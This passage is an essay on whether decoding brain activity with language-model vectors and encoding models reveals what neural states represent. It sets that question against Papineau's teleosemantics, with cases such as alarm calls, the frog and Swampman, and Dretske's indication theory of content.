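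This is impressive for a decoder trained only on single words. Pereira and colleagues describe it as decoding the meanings of sentences, but an average of word vectors ignores word order, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have the same vector. Gauthier and Ivanova add that word vectors capture many things besides meaning, including word frequency, aspects of syntax, and relations such as that between "dog" and "animal". One could equally well say the decoder recovered "elements of syntax". The result fits all these descriptions, and the people reading the sentences are obviously doing more than any one of them captures.

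Pereira and colleagues had themselves noticed that the choice of vectors made little difference. When they replaced GloVe with skip-thought vectors, which come from a network trained to reconstruct the sentences before and after a given one, the results were "virtually the same".

### Seven targets for the same scans

Gauthier and Ivanova extended this comparison to seven ways of representing a sentence. One was the GloVe baseline, and the other six came from neural networks trained for different tasks. Each network turns a sentence into a vector, which it uses to perform its task.

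| Source of the vectors | Training task | Decoding result |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | capture which words occur together | among the best four |
| skip-thought | reconstruct neighbouring sentences | among the best four |
| InferSent | judge whether one sentence follows from another | among the best four |
| DisSent | work out how sentences relate in a discourse | among the best four |
| ConvS2S | translate English into French | above chance |
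| order-embeddings | match captions to images | above chance |
| IMDB | judge whether a text is positive or negative | at chance |

For each reader and each set of vectors, they fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It finds the weights θ that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖rᵢθ − mᵢ‖² + α‖θ‖²

Here rᵢ is the reader's brain activity for sentence i, mᵢ is the vector for that sentence, n is the number of sentences, and α sets the strength of the penalty, which limits how much the regression fits noise.

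To score a decoder, they took its predicted vector for each scan, ranked all 384 sentence vectors by distance from it, and noted the rank of the correct sentence. They averaged these ranks over sentences and then over readers to get the mean average rank. A perfect decoder would score 0, and guessing would score 192.

The best decoders scored about 100, or roughly 0.74 on Pereira and colleagues' scale. This is far better than guessing but still crude. The passages covered 24 topics with 16 sentences each, so a decoder that always identified the topic but nothing more about the sentence would score between 7 and 8.

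The four best sets of vectors did not differ significantly from one another, although their training tasks ranged from tracking which words occur together to judging whether one sentence follows from another. The translation and caption networks did less well, but still better than chance. Gauthier and Ivanova infer that the method is too weak to identify the reader's task, not that people translate sentences and match them to pictures as they read. In their view, it shows only that the brain is solving "*something* in the intersection of these diverse tasks".

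Sentiment analysis was the one failure, but this is not strong evidence that the readers' brains ignored sentiment. The sentences were plain factual statements about things like pianos and piranhas, so they contained little sentiment for the network to detect.

### Is the tie informative?

The obvious reply is that the four best sets of vectors tied because they have a lot in common. Gauthier and Ivanova checked this by using each set of vectors to predict each of the others. The four that were easiest to decode from the brain also predicted one another relatively well, and in general, vectors that GloVe could predict were easier to decode. One can write the vector that network k assigns to a sentence as

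mₖ = Aₖs + uₖ

where s is information that all the networks share, Aₖ is the way network k expresses it, and uₖ is whatever is peculiar to network k. If brain activity predicts s, it will predict part of every network's vectors, even if it carries no information about any of the uₖ.

There is good evidence for such a common factor. *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations* (Antonello, Vo and colleagues, 2021) compared 100 representations taken from language networks and word vectors. A single dimension accounted for 22% of the variation in how well they predicted one another, and a representation's place in the overall structure predicted how well it fit each part of the brain. The common factor in Pereira and colleagues' scans may be fairly simple. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) found that sentence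 length, sentence position and word vectors explain most of a later language model's fit to those scans.

I think defenders of decoding are right that the method found information, s, that the brain and several networks share, probably related to the words in the sentence and what they are about. But if the decoder succeeds because of s, its success with the translation or inference network is no evidence that the brain performs that network's task.

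Another reply is that Gauthier and Ivanova used one coarse measure on eight people. The rank measure only requires the predicted vector to be nearer to the correct sentence than to the others, so it can miss large differences in how well the vectors match. The experiment may also have been too small for real differences to reach statistical significance.

A follow-up by one of the same researchers supports this reply. Gauthier and Levy (2019), in *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, used the same scans but started from a single network, BERT, which had learned to fill in missing words. They trained copies of it further on different tasks, so the copies differed in task but not in architecture. They measured both the rank and the squared error of the predictions, and compared each reader's results before and after the extra training.

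This time the results differed between tasks. Extra training on question answering, inference or sentiment made the network's vectors harder to decode on both measures, while training on recognising paraphrases made no significant difference. The best results came from training the network to predict missing words in paragraphs whose words were in random order. This training improved decoding on both measures, even though it destroyed much of the network's information about syntax.

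The 2018 tie therefore does not show that every comparison must fail to distinguish tasks. But a better measure can produce a clear winner without identifying the task the brain is performing. None of the readers in the 2019 study was performing the winning task, since they were reading ordinary sentences in the normal order. Gauthier and Levy suggested that fMRI might be too slow to pick up syntactic processing, that a linear decoder might miss it, or that the readers, who had only been asked to think about the sentences, might have read them superficially. They did not conclude that the brain ignores syntax.

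The best-performing models also differ between methods. In *Neural Language Taskonomy*, Oota, Arora and colleagues (2022) used encoding instead of decoding, predicting Pereira and colleagues' scans from ten versions of BERT trained for different tasks. The best predictors included the networks trained to recognise names, to work out which expressions refer to the same thing, and to divide sentences into phrases. The last is a syntactic task, which fits awkwardly with the success of scrambled paragraphs. For people listening to stories, the best predictors were networks trained for paraphrase, summarisation and inference. Oota and colleagues suggest that reading may engage the operations their best networks perform, but a good fit is not enough to show that it does.

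The networks of 2018 are long superseded, so the tie is limited evidence about language models in general. But a network's fit to brain activity still does not show which task the reader was doing. A single current language model can translate, summarise and judge sentiment, so a good fit between its activity and a brain scan would be even weaker evidence that the reader was doing any one of these things.

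### Committing to a mechanism

Gauthier and Ivanova recommend three changes. The first is to test models that specify a mechanism and a task. The second is to divide the features of the input into sets. They cite a 2014 study in which Wehbe and others labelled each word of a story with visual, syntactic, semantic and discourse features, then compared how well each set predicted activity in each brain region. This can identify regions whose activity is predicted by one kind of feature and not another, instead of assuming that the whole brain shares a single semantic space.

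The third is to measure how much of a region's activity a model explains. A decoder can do well using a small part of the activity, which leaves open what drives the rest. Researchers can calculate what share of the activity an encoding model accounts for. Gauthier and Ivanova draw here on *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (2011), which treats encoding and decoding as complementary.

Their example of the first recommendation is *Identifying natural images from human brain activity* (Kay, Naselaris and colleagues, 2008). Two of the paper's authors looked at 1,750 photographs while a scanner recorded activity in their early visual areas V1, V2 and V3. Kay and colleagues fitted a model to each voxel using Gabor wavelets, which are small striped patches that fade out at the edges and resemble the preferred stimuli of many V1 neurons. Each model described the image position, orientation and stripe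 width that the voxel responded to most strongly.

The two people then saw 120 new photographs. Kay and colleagues used the models to predict the activity each photograph should produce, then matched each actual scan to the photograph with the closest prediction. They identified 92% of the photographs for one person and 72% for the other, compared with 0.8% by chance.

They also tested a rival model that included each voxel's preferred position but not its preferred orientation or stripe width. By extrapolation, this simpler model would fall to 10% accuracy with a set of about 126,000 photographs, while the Gabor model would do so at about 3 billion. The comparison is more informative than the 92% because it rules out a specific alternative explanation of the success.

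Gauthier and Ivanova regard this as evidence about how the visual cortex produces its representations. It is certainly better evidence than a decoder alone would provide, but Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a problem that they call the "feature fallacy". Encoding models like this one predict each voxel from a weighted sum of features, and different sets of features can yield exactly the same sums. The three units from earlier are an example. Since

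ab = (a + b − XOR) / 2

any voxel that is a weighted sum of a, b and AND is also a weighted sum of a, b and XOR. An encoding model with AND as a feature and one with XOR would fit equally well. Penalties on large weights, as in ridge regression, reduce this ambiguity but do not eliminate it.

Other studies share this problem. *Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex* notes that encoding models of the visual cortex often combine a fixed set of nonlinear features with a linear fit for each voxel. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning Improves Prediction of Human Brain Activity*, Güçlü and van Gerven (2014) replaced hand-designed Gabor wavelets with features a model had learned from unlabelled photographs, and predicted early visual responses better. Kay and colleagues' success therefore supports a range of possible mechanisms, all of which extract something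 like local orientation and stripe width.

Their model also doesn't specify which part of the brain uses these features, or for what task. Like an orientation tuning curve, it would fit equally well whatever the brain used the features for. Gauthier and Ivanova's best example is therefore still incomplete by the standard of their own first premise.

### Decoding what the subject does

The second premise, that decoding specifies no consumer and no task, does not hold for every decoder. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a decoder can predict the subject's behaviour instead of the stimulus. If it predicts people's judgments on individual trials, including their errors and response times, one can interpret it as a rough model of how the brain turns the activity into a response. In the three-unit system, a decoder trained on a stimulus feature succeeds with any of 16 functions. Training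 a decoder to predict whether the safe opens gives the weights (0, 0, 1), and training one on the light gives (1, 1, −2).

Decoders can sometimes distinguish tasks as well. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of attempts to recover language from brain activity, describes recordings from people who either tried to speak or only imagined speaking. The two conditions shared much of their content, but a direction in the neural population's activity associated with the intention to move helped distinguish them. This identifies which task the person was doing, but does not establish what that population contributed to it.

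Activity that predicts behaviour may not cause it, either. An area's activity can match the consumer's output because the area receives a copy of that output. Glaser and colleagues give the example of the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and the position of the body. Information about a movement could reach this area before the movement begins, because the motor cortex sends it a copy of the command. A decoder could then predict the movement from an area that did not help produce it.

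## Papineau's view: content depends on how a state is used

Gauthier and Ivanova cite David Papineau's theory, a form of teleosemantics, which explains the content of mental states by their biological functions. On this theory, what a state represents depends on how it is used, so one cannot know what it represents without knowing what responds to it and for what purpose. A decoder, however, can predict a movement from a copy of the motor command whether or not anything in the brain uses that copy.

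A trait's biological function is the effect for which natural selection, or learning, favoured it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* emphasises that something can have a function and fail to perform it. The pineal gland's function is to secrete melatonin, even in someone whose gland is too damaged to secrete any. Teleosemantics uses this distinction to explain how a representation can be mistaken.

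### Producers, consumers and alarm calls

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, takes the terms "producer" and "consumer" from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who made them familiar in a 1984 book. His schema has four parts:

- R is a state that the producer generates.
- B is the behaviour with which the consumer responds to R.
- E is the end that the consumer has the biological function of achieving.
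- C is the condition under which B will bring about E.

R then represents C, so it is true if C obtains and false if it does not.

Vervet monkeys in Kenya, for example, have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the leopard call run into trees, those that hear the eagle call look up, and those that hear the snake call look down. The producer is the monkey that calls, and the consumer is the monkey that hears it. For the eagle call, B is looking up and E is survival. Looking up helps a monkey survive if an eagle is nearby, so C is the presence of an eagle, and the call means "eagle".

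The call would keep this meaning even if clouds and low-flying aeroplanes set it off far more often than eagles did. Papineau does not claim that real vervets are this jumpy, but it is easy to see why selection might make them so. Suppose that looking up costs a monkey c, and that looking up when there is an eagle saves it from a loss of L. Looking up then pays on average whenever the probability p of an eagle satisfies

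p > c / L

If an eagle's attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a wasted glance, looking up is worthwhile even when 998 out of 1,000 alarms are false.

On Papineau's theory, the best correlate of a state need not be its content. Suppose a researcher records 1,000 of the monkeys' eagle calls and finds an eagle on 50 occasions and a cloud or an aeroplane on the other 950. The call is a much more reliable sign of something moving overhead than of an eagle. A decoder guessing from each call whether there was an eagle would do best by always answering "no", which would be right 95% of the time. The call still means "eagle", because the monkeys gained nothing from looking up at clouds. If it meant whatever sets it off, it would mean "eagle, cloud or aeroplane" and could never be mistaken.

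The producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal. Papineau thinks it plausible that vervets have three brain states, one for each call, and that their visual systems produce these states and their motor systems consume them. The states would represent leopards, eagles and snakes for the same reason the calls do.

In Papineau's theory, a consumer interprets a state simply by acting in a way that suits some condition. He points out that if a state got its content from someone's further thought about it, that thought would also need content, which leads to a regress. An experimenter who decodes brain activity does interpret it by thinking about it, but the activity had its content before anyone scanned it.

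### Edge detectors

A consumer's end E can be narrower than survival, and in perception it is often to produce a further representation. In Papineau's example, a mechanism in the visual system detects the edges of physical objects, and later mechanisms use its output to construct representations of whole three-dimensional objects. Here B is treating a particular place as the edge of an object, and E is representing the object correctly. B brings about E if there is an edge at that place, so the output represents an edge. The representation of the object gets its content in the same way, from the mechanisms that use it.

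Neuroscientists often describe orientation-tuned cells in V1 as edge detectors. Papineau's account explains why a tuning curve leaves their content open. Each of the readings Baker and colleagues list, such as an edge in the image or the boundary between two objects, would suit a different consumer. Suppose the border of a shadow makes a cell fire. If later mechanisms use the firing to work out where an object ends, the cell has misrepresented the scene. If they use it to find sharp changes in brightness, as in Marr and Hildreth's theory, the cell has represented the scene correctly, even though its tuning curve is the same in both cases.

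The theory also implies, reasonably, that the retina does not represent faces. Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, applies a similar theory to the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. Some structures there have the function of firing in a certain pattern when there is a dark spot in one part of the visual field, and mechanisms in V1 use this activity to find edges. So the activity represents something like a dark spot. It does not represent a face, however well a decoder might recover one, because the mechanisms that receive it do not respond in a way that suits faces in particular. The same reasoning applies to the retina.

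### The frog and the fly

When a fly passes, a signal in a frog's brain makes the frog snap its tongue at the fly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked in 1990 why this signal should represent flies rather than small, dark, moving things, since a healthy frog snaps at both.

Papineau's first answer is that functions are effects. Frogs benefited from catching flies, not specks of dirt, so the snap achieves its end only if its target is a fly. But catching a fly helps only if the frog swallows it, swallowing it helps only if nutrients reach the blood, and the nutrients help only if the frog goes on to reproduce. By the same reasoning, the signal could represent something to fill the stomach, a source of nutrients or an aid to reproduction. In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau (2003) calls this series a "concertina" of functions.

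To choose among them, he borrows an idea from the philosopher Karen Neander. One function of the lungs is to get oxygen to the muscles, but if the muscles don't get enough, the heart may be at fault. If blood leaves the lungs without oxygen, the lungs are malfunctioning. Oxygenating the blood is therefore their specific function, the one for which they alone are responsible.

This works well for animals with desires. The specific function of a desire for ice cream is to get its owner to eat some, whatever happens in the stomach afterwards. A belief that there is ice cream in the fridge is true if going to the fridge will satisfy the desire. Frogs, however, do not seem to have desires that draw on a shared stock of information. One visual channel guides their prey-catching, another steers them around obstacles, and a third makes them jump away from looming threats. A lesion can impair one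 of these abilities and leave another intact.

One can still apply Neander's test to the system that turns the frog's head and shoots out its tongue. If the frog catches a fly but cannot swallow it, this system has done its job. Its specific function is to catch flies, which suggests that the signal represents a fly. But the signal also contributes to larger systems, and each of these has a specific function of its own:

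| System | Specific function | Content of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| prey-catching | catch flies | fly |
| catching and swallowing | fill the stomach | stomach-filler |
| catching, swallowing and digesting | get nutrients into the blood | source of nutrients |

*Is Representation Rife?* considers two responses. One is to restrict content to systems with beliefs and desires, which would probably exclude the edge detectors in V1. The other, which the paper adopts, is to accept that simple states have content, but only relative to a system. Papineau argues that we attribute content to track when behaviour will have some further effect. Someone may want to know when the frog will catch a fly, or when it will be nourished, and would attribute a different content in each case. He asks only that people specify which system they mean.

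In 2016 Papineau withdrew this conclusion for the frog. Someone explaining how frogs fill their stomachs can divide the task into catching and swallowing without mentioning the signal, and needs to mention it only when explaining how the catching works. Papineau therefore assigned the signal to the prey-catching system alone and concluded that it represents a fly. Neander herself had concluded instead that it represents a small dark thing.

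This later argument depends on each of the frog's larger systems containing the smaller ones. It is less helpful for V1, which sends its output to several areas that work in parallel. Dividing the visual system into components does not assign an orientation-tuned cell to just one of these areas' systems. Papineau suggests elsewhere in the paper that if a visual state guides behaviours with several different ends, its content is the condition that ensures success in all of them. For a V1 cell, this condition might be as simple as a change in brightness at a certain angle, which is close to what a tuning curve measures. But establishing this would require finding out what the later areas do with the signal. If no single condition works for all of these areas, Papineau's system-relative contents from 2003 seem to describe the cell's content better.

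### Truth and usefulness

Papineau's theory ties truth to success, and critics object that a false representation can be as useful as a true one. The vervets' false alarms might seem to be an example, but Papineau replies that they are a drawback of the alarm system and never its function. A function need not be performed often if the benefit is large enough. Sperm, for example, have the function of fertilising an egg, though nearly all of them die without doing so.

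A false belief can also succeed by luck. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets water, but its belief has not performed its function, which was to direct behaviour suited to there being water in the stream. Papineau compares this to an insect whose camouflage makes a child laugh with delight, which scares off a bird. The camouflage saves the insect without performing its function of hiding it.

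Some beliefs may be useful because they are false. Suppose most people overestimate their social standing, and selection favoured this because it makes them more enterprising. Papineau replies that such a belief has two functions, just as large earlobes might help with both hearing and cooling. It raises self-esteem, and it guides behaviour towards whatever the person wants. Only the second function determines its content. If someone enters a popularity contest to win $100, an inflated view of their popularity will not get them the money. This reply is plausible because all beliefs guide behaviour, but few have the function of raising self-esteem.

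Devitt (1991), in *Naturalistic Representation*, raises further problems for Papineau's 1987 version of the theory, which required a type of belief to have a history of usually being true. Devitt objects that birds hunted by hawks mostly react to harmless birds and shadows, and they survive because they rarely miss a real hawk. This is a good objection to the 1987 version, but the 2016 version has no such requirement.

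Devitt also doubts that every belief has a function. Hair plausibly has one, but it would be strange to say that each hair has its own. Papineau answers with another of Millikan's ideas. A chameleon's camouflage system has the function of matching its skin to whatever is behind it. When the chameleon is on a particular brown branch, its skin colour has the function of matching that branch, even if no chameleon has ever been quite that shade. Similarly, a honeybee's dance can have the function of directing other bees to a place that no earlier dance has indicated.

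His objection about success is harder to answer. Papineau's C is the condition that *ensures* B brings about E, but a belief's truth rarely ensures success. Someone may believe correctly that there are lobsters in a bay, set traps there and lose them in a storm. If C must guarantee success, the belief would have to represent the absence of storms as well as the presence of lobsters. As Devitt notes, Millikan's version doesn't require this guarantee. For her, a belief's truth condition is the state of the world essential to explaining how the belief helped in the past. This seems better, but calm weather presumably helped in the past too, so whether her version excludes the weather depends on what counts as essential.

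### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, assembling a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks, talks and greets Davidson's friends. But no process of selection has shaped him, so according to teleosemantics his states have no functions and represent nothing. This is hard to believe of someone who avoids obstacles and answers questions. An experimenter would get the same decoding results from Swampman's brain as from Davidson's.

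Some defenders of teleosemantics accept that Swampman represents nothing. They compare this to the discovery that whales are not fish, where a good theory overruled people's first impressions. Papineau goes further in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, arguing that the case is "not even the start of an objection". He presents teleosemantics as a scientific reduction, like the identification of water with H₂O, and not as an analysis of the everyday concept. Imagining a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition doesn't refute chemistry. He grants, however, that real swampmen would be a problem.

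Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have been real cases like Swampman. A random mutation could give one animal a new internal state that occurs when a predator is near and makes the animal flee, so that it survives and passes the mutation on. The state represents the predator in the offspring, because there it has a short history of selection, but it represents nothing in the parent, which lacks that history and yet behaves in exactly the same way. Such cases cannot be rare, since every type of representation must have had a first owner.

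Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, defends the thought experiment differently. He argues that Swampman illustrates scientific reasoning, using a logic similar to that of common experimental designs, and that the standard replies therefore fail to address it. It certainly seems that a neuroscientist could study how Swampman's brain guides his hand without asking where he came from.

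Some accounts make content depend on what the consumer does without appealing to a history of selection. Some philosophers define a function as a contribution to an organism's present or future survival, and others start from what satisfies its desires. Papineau thinks that little would be gained by dropping the history, because every real representational system has been selected, and nobody could work out such a complicated mechanism without considering what its parts are for. He compares this to insisting that a watch need not have had a designer. Peters's first animal shows that he dismisses these accounts too quickly, because its mechanism works before selection has acted on it. But the dispute makes little difference to experiments on V1, because on either account experimenters have to find out what responds to the activity and what that response achieves.

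### Does the theory find too many representations?

The problem of the frog is about which content a state has. Critics also object that teleosemantics counts too many things as representations in the first place. Salivary glands produce saliva when food is on its way, and the digestive system responds by preparing for the food, which raises the question of whether saliva represents food. Similarly, the hypothalamus releases the hormone vasopressin when the blood becomes too concentrated, and the kidneys respond by returning more water to the blood. Vasopressin has a producer and a consumer with matching functions, so it seems to represent the concentration of the blood.

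*Is Representation Rife?* argues that genes are not representations on this theory, despite talk of a genetic code. Representations adjust behaviour to circumstances that vary, whereas a normal gene simply leads to the construction of a particular protein.

Artiga defends a fairly generous version of the theory that counts activity in the retina, the thalamus and V1 as representation. The philosopher Tyler Burge objects that calling such simple states representations adds nothing to an explanation that already includes their sensitivity and biological function. Artiga replies that this assumes the two explanations compete. If being a representation just is having the right sort of functions, both explanations describe the same thing, as do explanations of a burn by heat and by molecular motion. He suggests that extra conditions might keep saliva from counting as a representation, but he is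 content to include hormones, which physiologists already call chemical messengers.

One such condition is that the producer must be able to detect the same thing from many different cues. Piping plovers, small shorebirds, put on a distracting display when a predator approaches the nest, and they can detect the danger from many different sights. Argentine ants remove dead nestmates in response to specific chemical cues. On this condition, some philosophers would grant representations to the plovers and not to the ants. Artiga objects that this difference may affect only what the two animals represent, not whether they represent anything. The condition also seems to exclude too much. Honeybees that smell a familiar flower in the hive may fly to a place where they have found that flower before. They probably detect the scent by a single chemical route, so they would fail the condition, even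 though their response draws on memory and can change with reward.

The alternative is to require an active consumer, one that can act independently of the signal. In a flintlock pistol, the trigger mechanism produces a spark and the gunpowder responds by exploding, but it would be odd to say that the spark represents the pull of the trigger, because the powder only reacts to the spark. Requiring only that the consumer can produce the same behaviour for other reasons is too weak. A second hormone with the same effect on the kidneys would meet that requirement without making vasopressin any more like a representation.

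A stricter version requires separate mechanisms for detecting the signal and generating the behaviour. The kidney fails this test because its vasopressin receptors are part of the machinery that reabsorbs water. The bee passes because it can fly without smelling anything, and the mechanism that responds to the scent only helps determine when and where it goes.

Whether an edge detector in V1 meets the stricter condition depends on which behaviour one considers. The motor mechanisms that produce an animal's movements are separate from the mechanisms that respond to V1, so the detector has an active consumer relative to a movement. But in Papineau's example, the consumer's function is to construct a representation of an object, and the mechanism that responds to the edge signal may be part of the mechanism that constructs the representation. If so, showing that the detector meets the condition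 would require following the signal past the next stage of vision to something the animal does.

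## Dretske's view: content depends on what a state has the function of indicating

Dretske, the other philosopher whom Gauthier and Ivanova cite, started from what a state depends on, which is much closer to what a decoder measures than Papineau's starting point, what responds to the state. His 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* explained content in terms of information. In later work he relied increasingly on biological function, because information alone cannot explain how a representation can be wrong.

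### Why information cannot be false

Dretske summarised the book in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). On his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge's reading carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. Dretske applies the definition to neurons too, saying that the firing of a cluster of retinal cells may carry the information that there is a sharp change in light intensity. The definition gives each individual signal a content, unlike mutual information, which is an average over all the signals a channel might transmit.

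Dretske argued against lowering the required probability below 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that an animal is brown (probability 0.91) and the information that it is a dog (also 0.91) without carrying the information that it is a brown dog, since the probability of both might be only 0.83. Fodor replied that this problem disappears if "brown" and "dog" get their contents separately and are then combined. Dretske also argued that information would be lost along a chain. If each stage of a pathway matched the previous one with probability 0.91, and errors never cancelled out, the tenth stage would match the source only 39% of the time.

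No real gauge or neuron is reliable in all circumstances, so Dretske calculates the probability with some background conditions held fixed, such as the gauge's spring being intact. He admits that the choice of conditions is partly pragmatic. He also requires more than a correlation. If one person happens to dial a number whenever a stranger dials a different one, the ringing of one phone carries no information about the other call, even though a decoder could use it to predict that call for as long as the coincidence lasted.

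In his later work Dretske calls this relation indication. Tree rings indicate a tree's age, and a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the dependence need not be a law of nature. If people made doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to press them, a ringing bell would no longer indicate a visitor.

A state that occurs without F does not indicate F, so no state can indicate F falsely. But a fuel gauge stuck at half full when the tank is empty gives a false reading. Dretske explains this error by saying that the gauge has the function of indicating the fuel level and is failing to perform it. In *Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1984), he defines a representational system as one whose function is to indicate, by its states, how things stand with something else. A car's tachometer, for example, represents the engine's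 speed because its function is to indicate that speed.

### How learning confers a function

Instruments get their functions from the people who make and use them. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to convey that information, and it still means water where a mapmaker has put a lake in the wrong place. Dretske proposed that neural states get their functions from learning. A child who learns what birds are from examples and corrections develops an internal state that responds to the information that something is a bird. If an aeroplane later triggers this state and the child says "bird", the child has a false belief.

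Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* describes the process in more detail. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate it with a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on:

1. Some internal state C indicates that the light is on.
2. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets food.
3. After repeated rewards, C begins to cause lever-pressing, and it does so because it indicates the light.
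4. C thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, and so represents it.

The "because" in step 3 depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause. Lockery and Stich imagine a thermostat that opens a garage door when the house gets warm. The heat triggers the opening, but a different cause explains why someone wired the thermostat to the door and not to the furnace. Perhaps the owner had found that opening the door cools the house. Dretske calls this second kind of cause a structuring cause. In the rat, the activity of C triggers the press, and the fact that C indicates the light explains why the rat's brain connects C to pressing.

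Lockery and Stich compared this account with what neuroscientists knew about *Aplysia*, a sea slug that withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. Each sensory neuron in the siphon responds to touch in a particular region, and these neurons connect directly to the gill's motor neurons. When experimenters repeatedly paired activity in one sensory neuron with a shock to the tail, that neuron's effect on the gill grew, while the effect of an unpaired neuron did not. This fits Dretske's account well, although learning strengthened an existing connection instead of creating a new one. The change took place at the synapse between the sensory and motor neurons, so a decoder applied to the sensory neurons might locate the touch no better after training than before.

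The account works less well for beliefs. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out that the belief that someone has insulted you may lead you to insult them back, to plot their downfall or to do nothing, depending on what else you believe and want. Learning could not, then, have recruited the belief to cause one particular movement. The same difficulty arises for a cell in V1, whose output contributes to almost everything an animal does by sight.

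Ludwig also objects that C has the function of indicating the light only once it already causes lever-pressing, so the function cannot explain why C causes it. C causes lever-pressing because it indicated the light earlier. This is a serious problem for Dretske's larger aim of showing that the content of beliefs explains behaviour, but a lesser one for his account of where content comes from.

### Bacteria with a compass

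In a 1986 paper, Dretske looked for a simple natural case of misrepresentation and considered certain bacteria that live in water and cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field. Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* explains that the field lines are inclined, so a bacterium that swims along them goes down towards the mud, where there is little oxygen and it can survive. A bar magnet held nearby can instead lead it up into water with more oxygen, which kills it.

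Whether the bacterium has made a mistake depends on what its magnets have the function of indicating:

| What the state represents | In the normal habitat | When a bar magnet leads the bacterium upwards |
|---|---|---|
| direction of oxygen-free sediment | correct | mistaken |
| direction of the earth's magnetic north | correct | mistaken |
| direction of the local magnetic field | correct | correct |

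Dretske concluded that this was not a clear case of misrepresentation, because one can plausibly describe the function in any of these ways. Giving the bacterium a second sense would not help. If it could also find the mud by its dim light, the state might have the function of indicating "local magnetic north or dim light", in which case it would again be correct near the bar magnet.

The same problem arises in human vision. Your perception of a chair indicates both the chair and the pattern of light it reflects. In 1986 Dretske tried to solve this by restricting representation to creatures that can keep learning new ways of detecting the same thing. Such a creature has no fixed list of cues that its state could represent instead of the chair. Barry Loewer replied that the list becomes fixed when the creature dies. The restriction also ruled out innate representations, and by 1988 Dretske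 required learning only for the kind of content that explains behaviour. The content of innate states therefore remains as uncertain as that of the bacterium's magnets.

### Close to decoding, but not the same

A decoder uses the probability of a feature given the activity, which is the quantity in Dretske's definition of information. *Representation Re-construed* discusses the common claim in neuroscience that V1 neurons represent edges because they respond reliably to edges, an idea that the philosopher William Ramsey calls the "receptor notion" of representation. Dretske made almost the same claim in 1984, when he wrote that a neuron represents an edge's position and orientation by indicating a change in light intensity. But he had just defined representational systems as those with the function of indicating, and successful decoding by itself is not evidence of a function.

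Many of the rat's internal states, for example, probably indicate that the light is on. A decoder could recover whether the light is on from any of them, but training connects only some of them to the lever. On Dretske's theory, the others do not represent the light unless evolution or some other learning has given them the function of indicating it. Dretske compares information that cannot affect behaviour to the information in a photograph that covers a hole in a wall. The photograph may carry a lot of information about a black horse, but a picture of a white cow would cover the hole just as well.

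Dretske also distinguishes the information in a perception from what the perceiver believes. Someone who glances round a well-lit room may see all 28 people in it, so their visual experience contains the information that there are 28. But they have not counted and do not believe that there are 28. With good enough recordings, a decoder might recover the number from their visual cortex.

Dretske holds that recognising something requires discarding information. A computer program that recognises the letter A must give the same output whatever the letter's size and colour. Suppose a decoder can recover an apple's size, colour and position from a brain area, as well as its category. On Dretske's view, this counts against the area's activity being the belief that the object is an apple, although each additional success would look like further evidence of representation under the decoder's dictum.

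Ramsey thinks even Dretske's theory counts too many things as representations. A gun's firing pin responds reliably to the trigger and has a function because of this, but it would be absurd to say it represents the trigger. *Representation Re-construed* replies that scientists attribute representations only to systems they regard as organisms with goals. This seems to describe scientific practice fairly well, but it does not explain why organisms should be special.

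### Can pattern analysis identify a mistake?

If a brain state represents living things, it should be capable of error, for instance when someone mistakes a tortoise for a rock. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, argue that decoding alone cannot identify such cases. They imagine an experiment in which all the living things shown happen to be small and all the non-living things large. One neuroscientist trains a decoder to distinguish living from non-living, and another uses the same scans to train one for small and large. Both decoders work equally well because the two sets of labels divide the pictures in the same way.

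Suppose that both decoders put one of the animals in the wrong group. One neuroscientist could say that the brain misrepresented a living thing as non-living, and the other that it misrepresented a small thing as large. The decoding results fit both descriptions equally well. They are also consistent with the brain having made no mistake, since a decoder can misclassify the activity of someone who saw the animal correctly.

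Such coincidences are plausible. Haxby and colleagues decoded categories such as bottles and houses from the underside of the temporal lobe. Gessell and colleagues point out that Konkle and Oliva later found patterns in this part of the cortex that depended on whether the object shown was larger or smaller than a person in real life. An experimenter can separate size from category by adding large bottles and small houses. Gessell and colleagues accept this but reply that some other unnoticed feature might coincide with the new labels. This is true of any experiment, but each new control still rules out an alternative explanation.

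A reviewer suggested to Gessell and colleagues that researchers could study trials on which people make errors. If someone calls a cat a dog and their brain activity resembles the usual pattern for dogs, the activity seems to reflect what they took the animal to be. Gessell and colleagues reply that people also make errors because they are tired or press the wrong button, and that "dog" might still coincide with some other feature, but they acknowledge that this does not refute the suggestion. Error trials can at least show that activity follows the person's judgment rather than the picture.

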